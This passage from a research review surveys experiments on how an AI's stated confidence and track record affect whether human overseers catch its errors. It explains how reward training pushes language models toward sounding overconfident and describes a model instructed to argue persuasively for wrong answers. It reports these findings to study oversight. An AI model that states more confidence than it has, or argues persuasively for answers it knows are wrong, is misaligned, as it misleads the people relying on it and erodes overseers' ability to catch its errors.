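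An AI's answer can also change how confident people are in their own answers. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions on which the AI's advice was deliberately chosen to be wrong, and always let them decline to answer. With the AI available, people almost stopped declining, whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unasked. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without AI, but were nearly twice as confident. Paying people for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Accuracy fell because of the choice of questions, but it is a problem for oversight that people almost stopped saying "I don't know", because doubtful cases often need a second look.

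### When people resist a confident AI

In at least one kind of task, people moved away from an AI's confident verdicts. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether ten short statements about events such as car accidents and operations were true. Half of the statements were lies. For each statement, participants saw an invented AI lie detector's verdict on a slider from −50 (certain lie) to +50 (certain truth), and gave their own judgment on an identical slider. The detector was right 89% of the time for one group and 54% of the time for the other.

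Participants rated statements that the detector classified as lies an average of 19 points closer to the truthful end of the scale than the detector did. For statements it classified as true, their ratings shifted only 5 points in the other direction. Participants departed further from the detector's rating when it was more confident that a statement was a lie.

Part of this could come from measuring rejection as the distance between the two sliders. The participant's slider started in the middle. Someone who ignored the detector and barely moved their slider would end up about 5 points from a hesitant verdict and 45 from a confident one, so the distance would grow with confidence even if confidence had no effect on them. But that would happen equally for both kinds of verdict, and when the detector called a statement true, the distance didn't grow with its confidence. The experiment is therefore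 better evidence that people resist confident accusations than that confidence puts them off in general.

This resistance hurt people's accuracy when the detector was good. The accurate detector's ratings separated true statements from lies with an AUROC of 0.90, while the ratings of people who saw them reached 0.76. With the poor detector, people did about as well as the detector, scoring 0.57 to its 0.54.

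Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overrate their own ability to spot lies, and participants who thought they could outperform the detector did move further from its verdicts. People also tend to assume that others are honest, and may hesitate to call someone a liar based on a machine's verdict. Participants earned nothing extra for being right and weren't told what would happen to anyone they accused. The researchers think that knowing the consequences might make people even more reluctant to accept a confident accusation.

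## What happens when the AI is confident and wrong?

Outside that lie-detection task, confident advice usually persuades people more, so an overseer is more likely to give up a right answer when the AI states a wrong one confidently.

### Confident errors on logic puzzles

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, measured how often this happens. In their judge-advisor experiment, 184 people worked on 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. The AI's suggestions came with a note saying it was highly, moderately or slightly confident. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on exactly 10 puzzles. People working alone in a pilot study got only about 26% right, so even an AI that was right half the time was more accurate than they were.

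On eight puzzles, the AI's confidence matched its answer (it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence), and participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On seven puzzles, the confidence was misleading (the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence), and accuracy rose by only 2 points. The AI gave medium confidence on the other five.

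The study reports participants' mistakes as odds. For wrong advice, the odds are the number of times people gave up a right answer divided by the number of times they kept it. Odds of 0.46 at high confidence therefore mean a probability of 0.46/1.46, or 32%. The table shows the other odds converted the same way, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| AI's stated confidence | Gave up a right answer after wrong advice | Stayed wrong after right advice |
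|---|---|---|
| High | 32% (25–38%) | 35% (31–39%) |
| Medium | 7% (5–11%) | 59% (53–65%) |
| Low | 12% (8–17%) | 86% (83–88%) |

People gave up a right answer more than twice as often when wrong advice came with high rather than low confidence. The difference was even larger when the advice was right. People who had started with a wrong answer accepted the correction 65% of the time at high confidence and 14% at low confidence. Low confidence therefore helped people keep their right answers but also led them to reject most corrections.

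People lost a third of their right answers after confident wrong advice, but few had a right answer to lose. If 26% start out right, as in the pilot, and nobody else finds the right answer after wrong advice, overseers would catch about 18% of the AI's confident errors and 23% of its hesitant ones. Most of these errors would have got through anyway. An overseer who is right 80% of the time alone has more right answers to lose, and at the same rates would catch 55% of confident errors and 70% of hesitant ones, although someone that good at the task might also be less likely to give up a right answer.

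### Problems with the 20-point gap

The gap between 20 points and 2 does not measure the benefit of better calibration. Fregosi and colleagues sorted the puzzles by whether the AI's confidence matched its correctness on each one, but calibration is a property of many answers together. Even a perfectly calibrated AI makes some confident errors, and under this sorting, every one of them counts as miscalibrated. Anyone who follows confident advice and ignores hesitant advice will do better on the "calibrated" cases, however well calibrated the AI is.

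The rates in the table can roughly account for the gap the study found. If 26% of people start out correct, confident correct advice raises accuracy by about 48 points and hesitant wrong advice lowers it by 3, for an average gain of 23. Confident wrong advice lowers accuracy by 8 points and hesitant correct advice raises it by 11, for an average gain of 1. The small gain on the misleading puzzles therefore seems to combine harm from confident errors with some benefit from hesitant correct answers.

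The study also reports the same odds, 0.46, for giving up a right answer under "high confidence" and under "miscalibrated" confidence. These count as one finding because both figures come from the cases where the AI was wrong and highly confident.

A more serious problem is that every participant saw the same puzzles in the same order, with the same advice and labels. The puzzles with confident wrong advice may have been harder than those with hesitant wrong advice, or the AI's wrong answers more tempting. The confidence intervals don't account for this, because each row has hundreds of responses but only a handful of puzzles. People also gave up fewer right answers when the AI's stated confidence was medium than when it was low, which is odd if the label was driving their choices, though those two intervals overlap. Assigning the labels at random for each participant would have solved the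 problem.

The direction of the effect is believable because it fits the confidence heuristic and older experiments on human advisors, but the 32% figure is much less certain.

### An AI that is slightly too sure

Of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label was accurate on eight and misleading on seven, so it was almost useless. A more common fault is confidence that is somewhat too high or too low on average. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on this, with 126 people each. Participants decided whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, saw an AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and decided again. The AI was right on 70% of photographs for everyone, but its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

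After ten practice photographs without feedback, participants judged whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident AI chose the correct description. Random guessing would have produced 33%. Most participants assumed the AI's confidence was about right.

In the second experiment, the researchers told participants which kind of AI they had. They also gave feedback after each practice photograph and, at the end of the practice, told participants how accurate they and the AI had been. About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. The table shows what both groups then did on 30 more photographs, again without feedback.

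| AI's average confidence | Switched to AI's answer | Switched, after warning and feedback | Accuracy gain from advice | Accuracy gain, after warning and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 45% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (well calibrated) | 57% | 59% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 46% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

People lost over a third of the benefit of the advice when the AI's confidence was miscalibrated by only ten points, and warning them about the miscalibration didn't help. After the warning, people with the overconfident AI switched to its answers far less often. They accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Their trust in the AI's answers fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although the answers were as accurate as before.

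The warning may have made people overcorrect. Its example was an overconfident AI that stated 90% confidence but was right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one.

Li and colleagues also report a "misuse rate" for switching to wrong answers, which was 28% with the well-calibrated AI and 41% with the overconfident one. They define this rate as a percentage of tasks, but the AI was wrong on only 30% of tasks, so it must be a share of something else. The difference is good evidence that overconfidence led to more wrong switches, but we can't tell from it how many more.

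People can learn to reinterpret an AI's confidence under easier conditions. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants predicted whether an AI's answer was right using only its stated confidence. They got steadily better with practice, even when higher confidence meant lower accuracy. The task may have been easier because they had no opinion of their own to weigh against the AI's. Ten practice photographs may also have been too few.

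### When exaggerated confidence helps

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that exaggerating an AI's confidence can make people more accurate. Their experiment used four tasks with two possible answers each, such as choosing which of two periods a painting came from or whether a comment was sarcastic. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants and was roughly calibrated. People answered on a slider, saw the advice marked on it, and could then move their answer.

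In an earlier round of the study, people had ignored the advice about half the time. The researchers fitted a model of how people used the advice, then used it to find how to distort the AI's confidence so that final answers would be most accurate. They converted the confidence into log odds (the logarithm of the odds of being right), multiplied by one number, added another, and converted back. For example, adding 1 to the log odds turns 50% into 73%, 70% into 86% and 90% into 96%. The adjustment doesn't change the advice or the order of answers from least to most confident.

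New participants who saw the exaggerated confidence were more accurate than those who saw the original confidence. Among British participants, the improvement was 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for recognising cities. The improvement was statistically significant across all the American and British data.

This result conflicts less with the 2026 puzzle study than it seems to. Exaggerating the AI's confidence didn't change the order of its answers from least to most confident, whereas the labels in the puzzle study were misleading almost half the time. The experiment by Li and colleagues is a closer comparison because it also varied the general level of confidence, and it found that overconfidence did harm.

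The difference probably comes from how much more accurate the AI was than the people. The advice on paintings was right 90% of the time, and people alone were right 64% of the time. If their errors were independent, the AI would be right and the person wrong about five times as often as the reverse, so nearly anything that makes people switch to the AI's answer more often will help. For sarcasm, where the advice was right 78% of the time and people 73%, the ratio is only 1.3 to 1. It is about the same for the city photographs used by Li and colleagues, where the figures were 70% and 65%. Consistent with this, Vodrahalli and colleagues found larger gains on the tasks where the advice was more accurate.

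The researchers' measure of success was also the accuracy of all answers together, which can rise while people catch fewer errors. Their behavioural model predicted that people were most likely to revise an answer when the advice was confident and wrong, because most people had started with the right answer and the advice contradicted it. Exaggerating confidence should therefore lower the catch rate even where it raises accuracy. That makes it a bad idea for someone whose job is to stop rare, serious errors, even if it works as intended. The researchers also say that the method misleads users and isn't suitable for practical use.

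### Confident wording

People who use chatbots mostly see confidence expressed in words rather than percentages. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave multiple-choice questions to nine language models from 2023. The models rarely said how sure they were unless prompted. When prompted, they used confident phrases more often than doubtful ones, and 47% of the answers with confident phrases were wrong. Those models are now obsolete, but the paper's tests of how people read such phrases are still useful.

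In one test, 25 people saw difficult questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's". They chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the opening was confident or plain, such as "The answer is", and about 10% of the time when it was doubtful. Participants were unlikely to know the capitals, so the test is weak evidence about whether people catch errors, but it suggests that they treat an answer with no stated confidence as a confident one.

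Another 25 people played 50 rounds with feedback, earning a point for relying on a right answer and losing one for relying on a wrong answer. The AI gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, and people accepted them 73% of the time. In the last 30 rounds, the AI always sounded confident when it was right and doubtful when it was wrong, but these people still scored only 86%. A group whose AI had earlier sounded doubtful about five right answers scored 98% in the same rounds. Early overconfidence seems to do more lasting damage than early underconfidence, though the groups were small.

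### How often current models are confident and wrong

A model can still make many confident errors at the AUROC of roughly 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found on factual questions. In their simulation, a model at the top of that range had to withhold about 28% of its right answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%. This loss became negligible only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which no method they reviewed had reached on tasks that depend on knowledge.

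In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six leading models in September 2026. Each model worked as a financial analyst, searching a folder of invented documents to answer 41 questions, each asked three times. When the folder also contained irrelevant documents, the models gave 167 wrong answers with a stated confidence, and 120 of these (72%) had a confidence of 80 or more out of 100. Those 120 answers were about 16% of all answers in that condition.

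The true share is probably lower. The automatic grader marked some right answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". With a provisional correction, the share of wrong answers at 80 or more fell to about half. The test is also small, and its author works for a start-up. Still, confident errors remained common under every scoring method Sánchez tried.

The models differed in how closely their stated confidence matched their accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave almost every answer a confidence above 90. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98, but only about 82% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 had an average confidence of about 94 for its answers in the same range. Of those, 95% were right when the folder held only relevant documents, and 89% when it didn't. An overseer who moves from one model to the other would have to relearn how likely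 an answer is to be right when the model gives it a confidence of 95.

The gap between confidence and accuracy was much larger when a model predicted its own success at research. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate for the 87 suitable conjectures was 62%, but it settled only nine (10%). The estimates still helped to rank the problems (AUROC 0.71). Keeping only problems rated at 50% or more will exaggerate overconfidence, because it selects for those the model overrated. The model also gave its estimates before attempting the problems, while an overseer usually sees confidence in a finished answer.

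Sometimes a model's stated confidence also fails to rank its right answers above its wrong ones. For five of the six frontier models in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), confidence was either unrelated to whether an answer was right or higher for wrong answers. This result comes from a single unusual task, guessing a writer's age. The models' average confidence differed widely, so the confidence stated with an answer mostly reflected which model gave it.

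Other results are better. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and compared them by Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). If an answer's true chance of being right is *p* and the model states *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

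Lower scores are better. The last term is the penalty for misstating confidence, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% confidence gives an expected score of 0.21, and stating 95% gives 0.27.

A model that guessed among four options and stated 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about the same as a volunteer with internet access. Claude was slightly underconfident on all four types of question. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing with 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, the same as a model that always states 100% confidence and is wrong 37% of the time. The questions included facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk on a particular day, so the scores may not carry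 over to ordinary work.

AI models make many errors without stating how confident they are. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scores them on factual questions with an index that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and scored 46 on the index. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its scale suggests, the model answered 22% of the questions wrongly and declined only 10%. If it gave those wrong answers without hedging, most readers would take them as confident.

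### Why models sound too sure

A language model first learns to predict text, and then its developer usually trains it on human ratings. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices, then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike expressions of doubt, the language model learns to leave them out.

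Zhou and colleagues found signs of this at each step. Models not trained on human ratings used doubtful phrases more often than confident ones, while models trained on ratings did the opposite. A publicly available reward model gave plain phrases an average score of 4.03, confident phrases 0.82 and doubtful phrases −1.86. In the ratings used to train it, doubtful phrases appeared in 5.0% of rejected answers and 4.5% of preferred ones. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in rejected answers, so the raters seem to have penalized doubt rather than rewarded confidence.

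The raters may have had a good reason, since doubtful answers are more often wrong and these figures don't compare doubtful and plain answers of equal quality. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues for a stronger claim, that people rate confident-sounding answers higher whether or not they are right. Participants in the puzzle study also found high-confidence advice more useful than low-confidence advice (an average of 2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale), although they didn't know which advice was right. An overseer who rates answers this way may be helping to train a model that doesn't tell the next overseer when it is unsure.

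Models can also become overconfident without human raters. Suppose that in training a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns more on average than "I don't know", and sounding certain loses no points. According to a summary in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to imitate examples tend towards calibrated confidence, while models trained to maximise a reward become overconfident. Yona and colleagues also cite growing evidence that models are well calibrated before this later training, which then damages their calibration.

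A developer could instead include the Brier score in the reward, so that a model does best by stating its true chance of being right. That would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but it wouldn't give the model any new information about which of its answers are wrong.

Models also seem to favour their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in an answer when it appeared as their own and when it appeared as the user's. They were consistently more confident in their own, whether or not it was right. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answer was attributed to the user and as high as 60% when it was attributed to the model. An overseer might therefore get a less inflated estimate by pasting the answer into a new conversation as their own and asking whether it is right, though the experiment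 didn't test whether this helps people catch errors.

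## Does knowing the advisor's track record help?

When an AI's stated confidence is unreliable, an overseer can also consider its track record, or how often it has been right before. Overseers can learn this by using the AI and then finding out the right answers, or from someone else's accuracy figure. People rely more on advisors with better records, at least when they learn the right answers. But a good record can lower the catch rate, because people are less likely to question the advisor's next answer.

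### How advisors gain and lose a reputation

In the studies that introduced egocentric discounting, Yaniv and Kleinberger also looked at how people form opinions of advisors. Participants estimated the years of historical events, such as the signing of the US constitution, and saw an advisor's estimate with a range of possible years. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, they report that reputations formed quickly and that a good one may be easier to lose than to gain. People soon used more of the advice from good advisors but treated average and poor ones much the same, according to a summary by Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*

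It can be rational to react more strongly to errors than to right answers. Suppose an overseer doesn't know whether the answers an AI gives with 95% confidence are right 95% or 70% of the time. An error is six times as likely if the true figure is 70% (30% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds that the figure is 70% by six. A right answer is only 1.36 times as likely if the true figure is 95% (95% against 70%), so it divides those odds by 1.36. It therefore takes about six right answers to offset one error.

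People who never find out the right answers can still judge an advisor by agreement, as described earlier. If a person is right with probability *a* on yes-or-no questions, an advisor is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, then

probability that they agree = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

In an experiment in Jaquiery's *Psychology of advisor choice*, people judged which of two boxes held more dots and were right about 71% of the time. At that rate, an advisor who is right 80% of the time agrees with them on 63% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time agrees on 54%. The advisors differ by 20 points in accuracy but only about 8 points in agreement. Someone who is right half the time would agree equally often with both advisors, so agreement is least informative for the people who most need advice.

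People can still notice such differences when the advisor's errors are independent of their own. In the first experiment of *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation*, 46 people each made 500 judgments about dots with help from four advisors. Half of the participants heard a tone when their final answer was wrong, but the tone did not significantly change how much they favoured the better advisors. With 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the tone.

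### Confident errors

An error damages an advisor's reputation more if the advisor was confident about it. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues showed this with witness testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). In one of their experiments, described in the magazine The Psychologist, participants compared two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible.

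After two more experiments with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argued in 2008 that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy only until they have evidence of how well the two match. Children may not make this adjustment. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* found that five- and six-year-olds used an informant's confidence and accuracy, but only adults considered how well the two matched.

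These witness studies measured only credibility, but *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) also measured reliance. Participants estimated people's weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, with help from an invented advisor who had supposedly seen the whole body. The advisor's confidence averaged either 95% or 30%, and the advice on the first five photographs was either all correct or all incorrect.

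When participants in the first study learned the true weight after each photograph, they gave the confident, wrong advisor the lowest credibility rating, 2.23 out of 5, compared with 2.84 for the unconfident, wrong advisor. This makes sense, because a calibrated advisor with 30% confidence would get five answers in a row wrong 17% of the time, while one with 95% confidence would do so about once in three million runs of five. But the advisor's earlier confidence made no significant difference to how much people used its advice on five more photographs. Participants still moved their estimates 54% of the way towards the advice of advisors who had been wrong five times in a row, compared with 84% for those who had been right.

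In a second study, with 377 people, the researchers told some participants for free whether the advisor was right, let others find out by giving up a lottery ticket for a cash prize, and gave the rest no way to find out.

| Feedback on the advisor's accuracy | Weight of advice, confident advisor | Weight of advice, unconfident advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| At a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |
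| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

The difference in the top row is not statistically significant, but the other two differences are. Without feedback, people moved almost all the way to a confident advisor's estimate, whether the advisor was right or wrong. When people had to pay for feedback, only 35% of those with a confident advisor ever bought it, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one. An overconfident advisor can therefore keep a good reputation partly because people don't check whether it is right.

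### Learning an AI's record

An early experiment with a simulated AI advisor found that a few confident errors did lasting damage. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants played a betting game with 60 questions. For each question, they saw the AI's answer and confidence, judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then found out whether the AI was right. The questions were about invented facts, so participants couldn't use their own knowledge or look up the answers.

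After the first ten questions, the AI gave one group five wrong answers with 70–100% confidence. This group bet an average of 5 cents and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a control group. From then on, they earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 for the control group. Five right answers with low confidence reduced earnings slightly less, to 4.2 cents.

Another experiment varied how many confident errors people saw. By the last 20 questions, those who had seen five had largely relearned when the AI was right, judging 90% of its answers correctly, compared with 92% for people who had seen none. But they still bet less (5.3 cents against 6.8).

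Apart from the five errors, the simulated AI's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones unusually well. Its confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong, for an AUROC of about 0.96. Until the five errors, every answer with confidence above 55% had been right. People who use a real AI, with an AUROC nearer 0.75, should already expect some confident errors and might react less strongly.

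Reliance recovered better in the experiment by Leffrang and colleagues. Their 87 participants forecast a river's water level over ten rounds, with advice from what they believed was either an algorithm or a human expert. The first forecast from the advisor was badly wrong and the rest were good. Participants learned the true level after every round, and use of the algorithm's advice rose more over time than use of the expert's. Both groups also saw the advisor's average error over the previous 34 periods. This may have helped them recognise the bad forecast as an exception, but the experiment can't show whether it did, because it had no group that didn't see the figure.

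Participants in these experiments always received feedback. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without it. Students answered two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer each time. In the third experiment, it argued for the right answer on either all or none of the first four questions, and the researchers told only some students the right answers.

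For each student, the fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The model always argued for the wrong answer, so the share of students who kept their answer is the share who caught the model's error.

| The AI's first four answers | Catch rate with feedback | Catch rate without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 33% | 62% |
| All wrong | 79% | 52% |

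Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference to how many of its errors students caught. With feedback, students who had seen the AI fail four times caught most of its errors, but those who had seen it succeed four times caught only a third. Seeing proof of a good record seems to have roughly halved the catch rate, from 62% to 33%. Each group had only about 50 people, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

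It was reasonable for the students to trust the AI more after four right answers, especially since it had just corrected two mistakes they had been confident about. But a record that justifies more trust also makes the remaining errors harder to catch, which is a problem for an overseer whose job is to stop rare errors.

The AI's arguments also mattered. When the AI had a good record with feedback, 67% of students switched to the wrong answer after a conversation with it, compared with 25% when it gave only its answer.

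Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in an AI mostly starts high and falls when people see errors. In their second experiment, students felt unsure about the fifth question, and without any feedback the AI persuaded about 90% of them, whatever its record. The third experiment fits this conclusion less well, because feedback on a good record clearly increased the AI's influence on questions that students felt sure about. A fourth experiment, which always gave feedback, compared GPT-5 with human advisors. The AI persuaded 90% of people after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. Human advisors persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that was not significant.

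### Which record reveals the errors

An overall accuracy figure can hide the cases that an overseer most needs to check. Suppose the fact-checker's AI has given 1,000 verdicts, 800 with 95% confidence and 200 with 70%, and someone has checked them all. The table shows how many verdicts were right for sentences about dates and for other sentences.

| | At 95% confidence | At 70% confidence | All verdicts |
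|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 70 of 100 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 84 of 120 (70%) |
| Everything else | 690 of 700 (99%) | 126 of 180 (70%) | 816 of 880 (93%) |
| All sentences | 760 of 800 (95%) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |

The AI's overall accuracy of 90% doesn't help the fact-checker decide which verdicts to doubt. Its accuracy at each confidence level, in the bottom row, makes it look perfectly calibrated. Only its record on similar cases shows that when it states 95% confidence in a verdict about a date, it is right just 70% of the time. Those 100 verdicts about dates contain 30 of the 40 errors it makes at that confidence level.

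The difference is large enough to change a decision. If a fact-checker is 70% sure that a date is wrong but takes the AI's 95% confidence at face value, the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule gives an 89% probability that the sentence is accurate, so the fact-checker should switch to the AI's view. Using the AI's record on dates instead lowers that probability to 50%, which should leave the fact-checker undecided.

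A less accurate advisor can also be more useful if the overseer knows how accurate it is at each confidence level. Two of the advisors in Pescetelli and Yeung's dots experiment were right 80% and 60% of the time. Both said they were sure half the time, and they were always right when they said so. When unsure, the 80% advisor was right 60% of the time and the 60% advisor 20% of the time. An overseer could therefore follow the 60% advisor's sure answers, do the opposite of its unsure ones, and be right 90% of the time. The best possible result with the 80% advisor is 80%.

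People don't always make good use of an AI's track record, even when they know its overall accuracy. The puzzle-solvers in the study by Cohen and colleagues knew this figure but probably still turned down many good corrections. People also seem to apply what they learn about one kind of question to others. When the simulated AI in the study by Dhuliawala and colleagues made confident errors only on maths or only on trivia, people bet less on both, though the drop was larger for the kind with the errors.

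*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's reliance on an AI tool depends on which tasks it fails. The 577 participants watched a tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the easiest or the hardest. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

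Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often as before, using it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. From one error to five, that value fell by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so they may have doubted their own ability as well as the tool's.

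The average bid was not significantly different when the errors were on easy diagrams (23 cents) than when they were on hard ones (25 cents). But an average can't show whether people learned which diagrams to doubt. People who learned this would bid less on those diagrams and more on the others, and the two changes could cancel out.

A track record on similar cases must also include enough of them. If the fact-checker knew the truth for only ten dates on which the AI had stated 95% confidence, and the AI was right on seven, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy would run from about 35% to 93%. The fact-checker would have reason to doubt the stated 95%, but too little data to say what figure should replace it. An overseer who compares many small categories will also find some that look bad by chance.

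### Why overseers rarely have a reliable record

All of these records depend on someone finding out the truth, which often doesn't happen. Jones and colleagues point out that people usually ask an AI about things they don't already know. The outcome may come months later, depend on many other things, or never settle the question. In the example from Catalonia, a high risk score can help keep someone in prison, and then nobody learns whether that person would have reoffended if released.

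An organisation might compute an AI's track record by counting every answer its overseers approve as right. Uncaught errors then count as successes, so the record looks better when overseers catch fewer errors. In the table above, 30 of the AI's 100 verdicts on dates at 95% confidence are wrong. If overseers catch 20% of these errors and approve everything else, they reject 6 verdicts and approve 94. The AI's recorded accuracy is then 94%, which seems to confirm its stated confidence, but its true accuracy is 70%.

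Checking a random sample of approved verdicts against a reliable source would reveal this. Of the 94 approved verdicts, 24 are wrong, so a sample of 20 would contain about five errors. Whoever checks the sample has to find the correct answers independently, because someone who starts from the AI's verdict may miss the same errors.

Knowing how often an AI has been wrong doesn't tell people why it was wrong. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI deliberately argued for wrong answers on the first four questions. Participants who received feedback noticed that it was often wrong, but rated honest mistakes and instructions to mislead as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). Someone who mistakes deliberate errors for ignorance may expect the AI to be reliable on subjects it knows well.

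Track records also go out of date when the model changes. Jones and colleagues had to switch from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 partway through their research because OpenAI had retired the older model. The old record may not apply to the new model, even at the same stated confidence. An organisation can quickly build a new record by running the new model on old cases with known answers, but this leaves out cases whose answers nobody ever learned.

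## Does a confident answer make people check less?

An overseer can miss an AI's error by giving too little weight to evidence against the answer, or by never looking for that evidence. Most experiments on advice test only how people weigh evidence, because participants can't look anything up. At work, a fact-checker can open the source and a programmer can run the code, so the AI's stated confidence may also affect whether they check.

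### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an overseer believes that the AI is right with probability *c*. If the answer is wrong, a check will find the error with probability *d*. A missed error costs *L*, and the check costs *k*. Checking is worthwhile when

(1 − *c*) × *d* × *L* > *k*.

The left side is the average loss a check prevents. The table assumes that a check takes 10 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and that a missed error takes 100 minutes to fix later.

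| Believed chance that the AI is right | Average loss prevented | Cost of checking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 minutes | 10 minutes | Skip |
| 87.5% | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | Either |
| 85% | 12 minutes | 10 minutes | Check |

If the AI states 95% confidence but is right 85% of the time, an overseer who believes it will skip checks that are worth making. The average loss is only 2 minutes per answer, but the overseer catches none of the 15 errors in every 100 answers. Checking would have caught 12 of them.

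Faster checks can make up for this. If a link to the source cut the time a check takes to 3 minutes, checking would be worthwhile even at 95%. People also have to use the link, though, and the next section covers displays that changed how often they did.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who decides how many minutes to spend checking an AI's draft, where each extra minute is less likely to find an error than the one before. In one example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 to repair, and missing it loses 600 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%, of drafts contain an error.

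If 10% of drafts contain an error, the worker should check each draft for about 12 minutes, which catches 92% of errors. A worker who thinks the error rate is 1% will check for less than a minute and catch only 15%. This worker saves 12 minutes of checking per draft but loses 34 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted.

In this model, a good overseer's catch rate also falls as the AI improves, so a decline can be reasonable. If only 2% of drafts contain an error, the best checking time is about 4 minutes, which catches 58% of errors.

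Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer rather than on people. When its instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When they gave a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. People may respond less strongly to a stated error rate.

### Fact-checkers with a calibrated AI

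In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measured both how people weighed an AI's estimates and how much they checked. In the first stage, 1,501 adults in the United States each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. With each statement, they saw a link to a Google search and an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that the statement was true, which the researchers had calibrated. They earned 35 cents for each right answer, and the more accurate their own estimates were, the better their chance of winning $20.

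People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. Part of this difference may be because the statements the AI was sure about also seem to have been slightly easier for people.

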